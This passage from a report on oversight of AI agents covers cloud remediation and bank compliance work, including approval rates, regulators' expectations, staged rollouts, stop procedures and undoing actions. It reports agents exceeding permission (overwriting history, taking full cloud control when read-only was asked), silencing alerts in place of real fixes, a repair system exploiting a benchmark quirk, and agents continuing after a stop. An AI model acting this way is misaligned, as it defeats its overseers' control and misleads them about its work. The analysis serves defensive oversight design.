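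The reviewing model performed less well on commands that agents had issued in real work. In the March post, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond the user's wishes. In these misses, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. For example, a request to clean up a pull request does not permit an agent to overwrite the project's history. An approval should therefore name the exact action and object, and should not carry over to later actions.

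Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users choose their own mode and may use different modes for different kinds of work.

How the agent asks for approval also seems to matter. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, but only 3% of its requests to run single commands. These figures suggest that people engage more with a plan than with a stream of small requests, though they don't show how many more mistakes people catch, since some plans were probably rejected as a matter of taste. A remediation agent could present 20 buckets in one list, with the number of recent public downloads beside each, instead of asking 20 times.

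### Reviewing every action or only the risky ones

Requiring people to review every action can drive them to avoid review altogether. In Anthropic's data, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or disabled prompts for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

If an agent runs 10,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous, a person who reviews them all and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones will stop one or two. In Anthropic's March tests, the reviewing model blocked 0.4% of harmless commands and missed 17% of dangerous ones. At those rates, it would block about 40 harmless commands and eight dangerous ones, leaving 48 for a person to review. About one in six of those would be dangerous, so the person would have good reason to read each one. The other two dangerous commands would run without human review. The person could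 also release some of the eight by mistake, so the arrangement works only if they review the 48 more carefully than they would all 10,000.

Reviewing only risky actions requires sorting actions by risk correctly. GuardedAct's formula classed every restored configuration as safe, whatever the simulation predicted. Fixed rules should do the sorting, because an agent that has misjudged an action will also misjudge its risk. Inside Anthropic, for example, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing data, and auto mode blocked the agent when it chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

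A company also has to decide what happens when its reviewers are busy. Dai and colleagues' gate learned to send people fewer cases as their workload rose. At a high workload (0.8 in the simulation), it sent them 2.8% of cases, compared with 7.2% for a gate with a fixed threshold. The researchers present this as a sensible use of limited attention, and the three risk limits still applied. But engineers are often busiest during a large outage, when a wrong repair can do the most harm, so in production it would be safer to let cases wait for a reviewer.

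Filing compliance reports and fixing cloud misconfigurations call for different approval policies. A bank that files 10 SARs a day can have a person read every one, and each report is serious enough to justify it. A company with thousands of cloud findings cannot review every fix properly. An engineer who approves 200 changes in an eight-hour day has at most 2.4 minutes for each. Such a company can require approval for anything that changes permissions, affects shared settings or cannot be undone, and check a random sample of the rest. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, even in auto mode.

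### Who answers for a mistake

Recorded approval does not make a reviewer a real safeguard. The FSB's consultation report, published on June 10, 2026, describes human oversight as meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. An engineer with 2.4 minutes per change is hardly able to intervene, despite having the authority.

One of the 12 practices in the FSB's report covers human oversight. It suggests that firms prohibit some agent actions, require human approval at set points for others, and give each agent its own identifier. Firms that let agents make payments could require two people to authorise those above a certain value. The FSB also advises firms to investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, since they may not be checking them properly. The firm and the individuals in charge remain accountable even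 if software does most of the monitoring.

The FSB published the final version of its non-binding practices on October 15. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. That change supports stricter checks than a firm would use for staff, because a manager who knows an employee can usually guess which instructions the employee will misunderstand. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another FSB warning that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A firm should repeat its tests after such a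 change.

National regulators can punish firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, set out its expectations on November 24 in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Much of it concerns agents that deal with consumers or move money, but its position on responsibility also matters to a firm whose agent prepares reports. According to The Paypers' summary, *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether they build an AI system or buy it.

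Infosecurity Magazine reports that senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks of the AI used in their part of the business. Firms must also show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and which controls they need, in real time and under stress. The FCA can fine firms, bar individuals from regulated work and prosecute. A manager who cannot explain why an agent is allowed to close alerts without review would struggle to argue that they had taken reasonable steps.

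The FCA has not written new rules for AI. In October it published examples of good and poor practice under the existing rules, and National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes them. Some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. When problems arose, staff had no clear way to escalate them, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA also plans to extend its major-incident reporting rules to significant AI failures and near-misses. A wrong action that a reviewer or a recalculation stops just in time could count as a near-miss, so firms should log what their checks block as well as what they let through. The same article cites a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people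 make and carry out.

American banks have less official guidance on how to check an agent. The banking regulators' guidance on model risk, which covers how banks should test and monitor their models, excludes agentic AI. Banks still have the same reporting duties, so each bank has to set its own standards, such as how many wrongly closed alerts in a sample will suspend the agent. It should write these down before the agent handles its first case.

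## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

Some wrong actions will get past every check. The harm they do depends on how many systems the agent has changed, how completely an engineer can stop it, and how much of its work anyone can undo.

### Changing a few resources first

A staged rollout applies a change to a small part of a system and extends it further only if nothing breaks. Engineers developed this method to release new software. AWS (2021) described its own version to NIST, using a 2020 article by its engineer Clare Liguori.

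The change first goes to a single machine, which handles at most 10% of the requests in its location. It then goes to one region with little traffic, then to a busy region, and then to larger and larger groups of regions.

The software waits at least an hour after changing the single machine, at least 12 hours after the first region, and two to four hours after each later group. It can also wait for a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests of a certain kind, because an idle machine gives no evidence of whether the change works. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

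During the wait, the software monitors health measures such as the request failure rate and response time. It also monitors the team's other services, since a change to one can break another. If a measure crosses its limit, the software halts the rollout and restores the previous version, often before the engineer on duty has responded.

Google's *Canarying Releases* shows how sending a new version only a small share of traffic limits the damage it can do. If the new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. This small rise is easy to miss in the total, so Google compares the new version with the old one.

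The 240 bucket fixes from the earlier example could run in stages like this. The sizes and waits are illustrative.

| Stage | Buckets closed | Total so far | Wait before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 hour |
| 2 | 25 | 30 | 12 hours |
| 3 | 70 | 100 | 4 hours |
| 4 | 140 | 240 | None |

When the agent misreads the rule, every fix is wrong. If the health measures reveal this in stage 1, the agent breaks five buckets instead of 240. Because the agent misreads the rule in 5% of runs, this lowers the average number of wrong fixes per run from 12 to 0.25. Staging helps less when each fix has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The first five fixes are then all correct in 77% of runs (0.95 to the power of 5), and the mistakes appear one by one in later stages.

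The result depends on someone using the buckets during the wait. If only 24 of the 240 buckets have regular visitors, a randomly chosen first group of five has a 59% chance of containing none of them, in which case the agent moves on to stage 2 with no warning. For the first 30 buckets, the chance is about 3%. An engineer can reduce this risk by putting one or two busy buckets in the first group.

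A remediation agent also needs two health measures. The first is the share of downloads that a changed bucket refuses, compared with buckets the agent has not yet changed. The second is a test that tries to read the bucket from outside without credentials, and passes if the read is refused. Because a skip comment doesn't break anything, an agent that silences alerts instead of fixing the bucket would pass every stage without this test.

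The last group in the example starts 17 hours after the first, and any customer records in it stay exposed until then. AWS shortens the waits for urgent security fixes, but only after very experienced engineers review the change, and the team must watch the rollout. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage came from a change that skipped the stages. Cloudflare announced in May that it had finished its programme for safer configuration changes (*Code Orange*, 2026).

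A bank can introduce a compliance agent in stages, by type of alert, but it needs its own way to check the agent's work because an authority may take months to notice an error. For example, staff could work through the agent's first 20 alerts under a new rule themselves and compare their decisions with the agent's before it handles the next 200.

### What a stop has to reach

When an engineer presses stop, the model may end its session while other parts of the system keep running. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes several places where people can interrupt an agent, each with gaps. Stopping the model's servers leaves the agent program running, along with any tool calls it has already issued. If someone cuts off one tool, the program may retry or find another way to act.

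*Airlock* (2026) compares the stop functions in common toolkits and protocols for building agents.

| Toolkit or protocol | What an operator can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, through which agents give each other tasks | One task at a time | The task itself, because cancellation may fail |
| CrewAI | Nothing on demand, though runs have time and step limits | All work until a limit is reached |
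| OpenAI Agents SDK | A run in progress | Tools that cannot be interrupted midway |
| Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools | A request or task | The work, because the receiver may ignore the request |
| Microsoft's Semantic Kernel | A group of cooperating agents | Agents that have already received a message |

Revoking the agent's credentials is necessary but leaves gaps too. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a service may already have accepted work under the old credential, and that the agent may have started sub-agents or set up triggers that run later. A full stop for a remediation or compliance agent could therefore follow these steps:

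1. Turn on the stop flag in the tool program, so that it refuses every new change.
2. Revoke the credentials of the agent and its sub-agents. On AWS, temporary credentials normally work until they expire, so the engineer has to add a rule that denies all sessions that began before the stop.
3. Cancel queued jobs, scheduled triggers and pull requests that would merge automatically.
4. Halt the sub-agents and withdraw any open approval requests.
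5. Freeze submissions, so that the filing program holds every report the agent drafted.
6. Read the cloud provider's activity log to confirm that the changes have ceased.

The stop flag comes first because it works even if the agent keeps running. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tests a similar gate, which sits between agents and the systems they act on and blocks any action a cancelled agent attempts.

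Open approval requests are easy to forget, and a reviewer could approve a fix an hour after an engineer stopped the agent. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends testing a stop at every phase of the agent's work, including while it waits for approval, and repeating the approval test 30 times. Repetition helps catch the occasional run in which a tool starts at the same instant as the stop.

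The freeze on submissions does not pause legal deadlines, so compliance staff need a list of the held reports and their due dates.

Stopping an agent can also leave a job half done. If the agent has pointed the shop's website at a content delivery network but has not yet given the network access to the bucket, stopping it then leaves customers without pictures. An engineer needs a log of completed steps to decide whether to finish the job or reverse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends responses ranging from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating and terminating it. It makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects when necessary.

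Undoing what an agent did can take much longer than stopping it. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a conventional clean-up program that began deleting customers' network addresses because of a faulty request. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, but the repair took more than four additional hours, partly because the program had also deleted settings that depended on those addresses.

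### Which actions can be undone

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides actions into those that change nothing and three kinds that change something. A reversible action has an exact inverse. A compensable action has no inverse, but a follow-up action can produce an acceptable result, as a refund does after a wrong payment. An action is irreversible if every possible follow-up is either inadequate or too expensive.

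Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone recorded that state in full, whoever is acting can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The table applies these conditions to four actions.

| Action | What recovery can achieve | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
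| Closing a bucket after saving its settings | The exact earlier settings | Sales lost while the bucket was closed |
| Restarting an application | A running application | Anything held only in memory, such as half-finished payments |
| Deleting a storage volume | The data in the last surviving backup | Everything written since that backup |
| Sending a report to an authority | A corrected report | Whatever the authority did in the meantime |

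Even in the first case, undoing a change safely depends on what happens afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit text files and then tried three ways of undoing the edit. When someone else had changed the file in the meantime, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work. Merging the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping changes for a person to resolve. Before reopening the shop's bucket from saved settings, an engineer should therefore check whether a colleague has changed the bucket's settings since they were saved. GuardedAct's rollback confidence score can't account for such later changes, because it gives each type of repair a fixed value.

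Actions are hard to classify by reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility labels for 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 115 (57%) in the least reversible of five classes. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, so this was not an independent check. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 classed the tool as less reversible. The results still suggest that developers should be cautious about calling an action reversible.

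### Why recreating a resource is not a rollback

A rollback returns a system to its earlier state. If an agent deletes the shop's bucket, Terraform can create a new one with the same name and settings, and its next plan may show no changes to make. But Terraform won't restore the pictures that were in the bucket, because its file describes the bucket's settings and does not contain the pictures.

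A recreated resource can also differ from the original even when it has the same name. On AWS, if an agent deletes an access role and creates another with the same name, policies elsewhere that named the old role generally do not apply to the new one. A new encryption key cannot decrypt files encrypted with the old one. PocketOS recovered its database only because Railway had kept separate backups. Creating a new disk would not have restored the data. Reviewers should therefore treat "delete and recreate" in a plan as a deletion.

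### Agents with undo built in

Few agents can reverse what they did. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined. Fewer still could undo effects on outside systems, such as a payment or deletion.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system that repairs cloud failures under one rule: a failed fix must not leave the system worse than before. Separate agents detect the fault, diagnose it, attempt a repair and undo the repair if necessary. Only one agent may change the system at a time. The system measures how bad things are with a severity score:

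Severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken service commitments + w3 × unhealthy machines

The weights w1, w2 and w3 set how much each problem counts. Before a repair, the system records the current state and its severity. The repair agent may then run up to 20 commands. If severity is the same or lower afterwards, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses the commands one by one, starting with the last. In one example, a faulty new version of a program raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15.

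The system blocks any action it cannot undo, or replaces it with one it can. For example, a command to delete a file becomes a command to move it to a backup disk.

The researchers tested STRATUS on small simulated cloud systems with deliberate faults. With the 2024 model GPT-4o, it repaired 9 of 13 faults in one benchmark (69.2%), compared with 6 (46.2%) for the next-best agent. STRATUS averaged about 13.5 minutes per fault, while the next-best agent averaged under four.

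In a further test, STRATUS repaired two of the 13 faults when allowed only one attempt. It repaired three when it could retry without first undoing the failed attempt, and nine when it had undo and up to nine retries. The sample is small, but the gap is large, and undo plausibly explains it because each failed repair tends to leave the system more broken for the next attempt.

The second benchmark is less convincing. STRATUS repaired 9 of 18 faults, but in eight of the benchmark's problems it exploited a quirk of the test that let it remove the fault by restarting the affected programs. The researchers acknowledge that restarting might not fix a real misconfiguration. Research on cloud reliability generally has little evidence from live systems. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, found that of the 1,003 studies with a clear test setting, 66.2% used prototypes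 or testbeds and 15.8% used production data or live systems.

The rule would also allow some bad security fixes. Suppose every alert counts as 1 and the scanner's finding on the shop's bucket is the only alert, so severity is 1. The agent closes the bucket, which clears the finding but sets off an alarm about missing pictures. Severity is still 1, so the change stands. If no alarm covers the pictures, severity falls to 0 and the fix looks like a success.

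The guarantee assumes that undo works perfectly, which Chen and colleagues concede is difficult when a change affects an application's data or outside systems. It also applies only before and after each repair, so customers would still experience the period when severity was 30.

In *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), the agent responds after a harmful action. Developers write rules in ordinary language that describe an incident and how to repair it. After each relevant tool call, the agent checks whether an incident has happened. If so, it carries out the repair, ends the task and writes a new rule to block similar actions in future.

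The researchers tested AIR with GPT-5 on agents that write code, act in a simulated home or use a web browser. They report detection rates above 90% and repair rates above 95%. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, although the agent failed to complete 32 of those.

The repair rate excludes irreversible harm. For the coding agent, the researchers counted repairs in only 7 of 25 categories and marked the rest as irreversible. AIR detected all eight cases in which the agent deleted sensitive files but restored none of the files. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, some included the instruction "restore deleted file", which the agent could not do.

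For the coding agent, detection took about 7 seconds and repair took 10.5 seconds. If the remediation agent in the earlier example paused for 7 seconds after each change, it would make about five changes a minute instead of 12, and by the speed formula, that alone would cut the number of buckets affected in 20 minutes from 240 to about 100. But responding faster would not have restored a database like the one PocketOS lost.

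*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) instead limits which actions the agent can take without a person's approval. The system investigates possible intruders in a company's network. It may take reversible measures, such as quarantining an email, after a second model has checked the evidence, but irreversible ones need a person's approval. The agent must attach a rollback script to every action it proposes, and administrators can switch the whole system back to simple rule-based logging in under a minute.

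On eight days of network records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, 91% of the system's alarms were correct and it found 87% of the planted attacks. It took a median of 6.3 seconds to produce a recommendation. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report no tests of the rollback scripts, so no measurements support the design's main safety claim. The paper is also inconsistent about human approval. One passage lets reversible measures run automatically, but another requires a human click for any change to infrastructure.

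The rollback script is also a weak point because an agent that has misunderstood an action may misunderstand how to reverse it. The example bucket policy avoids this problem because ordinary code saves the old settings before each change, and an engineer can test the restore in advance.

### Correcting reports

A bank cannot undo a filed report, but it can correct the record. The method depends on whether a report was wrong, a report was missing, or the bank does not know how many errors there are.

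If the agent filed a SAR that wrongly said the restaurant owner wanted to avoid paperwork, the bank files an amendment. In the United States, this is a complete new report that the bank marks as a correction. It gives the earlier report's number and explains the changes.

If the agent dismissed a case that the bank should have reported, the bank files the report late, which still gives investigators information they would otherwise lack. A bank that finds a large backlog of unfiled cash reports should ask FinCEN whether to file all of them.

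If the agent applied a wrong rule for months, the bank needs a look-back review, in which staff re-examine past cases and file any missing reports. Sometimes a regulator orders one. The number of cases to re-examine depends heavily on the agent's log. Suppose the agent handled 1,000 alerts a week for 26 weeks and misread a rule that applied to 20 of them each week. If the log records which rule the agent used for each alert, staff can re-examine just those 520 alerts. Otherwise, they may have to go through all 26,000. The blank data field at Commonwealth Bank was a worse case, because nobody could work out how many alerts the software had failed to raise.

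None of these methods can undo what an authority has already done. By the time FinCEN receives the amendment about the restaurant owner, investigators may have asked other banks for her records or passed her name to another agency, and the correction may not reach everyone who read the first version. The bank may also have closed her account. Because the bank cannot tell her about the report, she has no way to learn of the error and challenge it.

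Correcting a quarterly return has similar limits, because American banks' returns are public and investors may already have traded on the wrong figures. If the deadline allows, a few days' delay before sending either kind of report is more useful than a fast correction.

### Telling the supervisor about an outage

A faulty cloud fix can also create a reporting duty. If an agent tightens a firewall rule and a bank's customers cannot log in, the bank may have to notify its supervisor even though no attacker was involved.

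A rule that US federal banking regulators adopted in 2021 gives banks up to 36 hours to notify their regulator after determining that a serious incident has occurred. One example the regulators gave is a failed system change that causes widespread outages. A company that provides services to banks must tell the affected banks as soon as possible if an incident disrupts, or is likely to disrupt, those services for four hours or more.

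The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, sets shorter deadlines for major incidents. A bank must send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send a fuller report within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the fuller one. Whether an incident is major depends on factors such as how many customers it affects and how long it lasts.

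Suppose the bank notices the login failures at 2 p.m. on a Friday and decides at 4 p.m. that the incident is serious enough to report. An American bank has until 4 a.m. on Sunday to report it, while a European bank has until 8 p.m. that Friday. The bank should therefore exempt this notification from the freeze on the agent's submissions and have a named person ready to send it.
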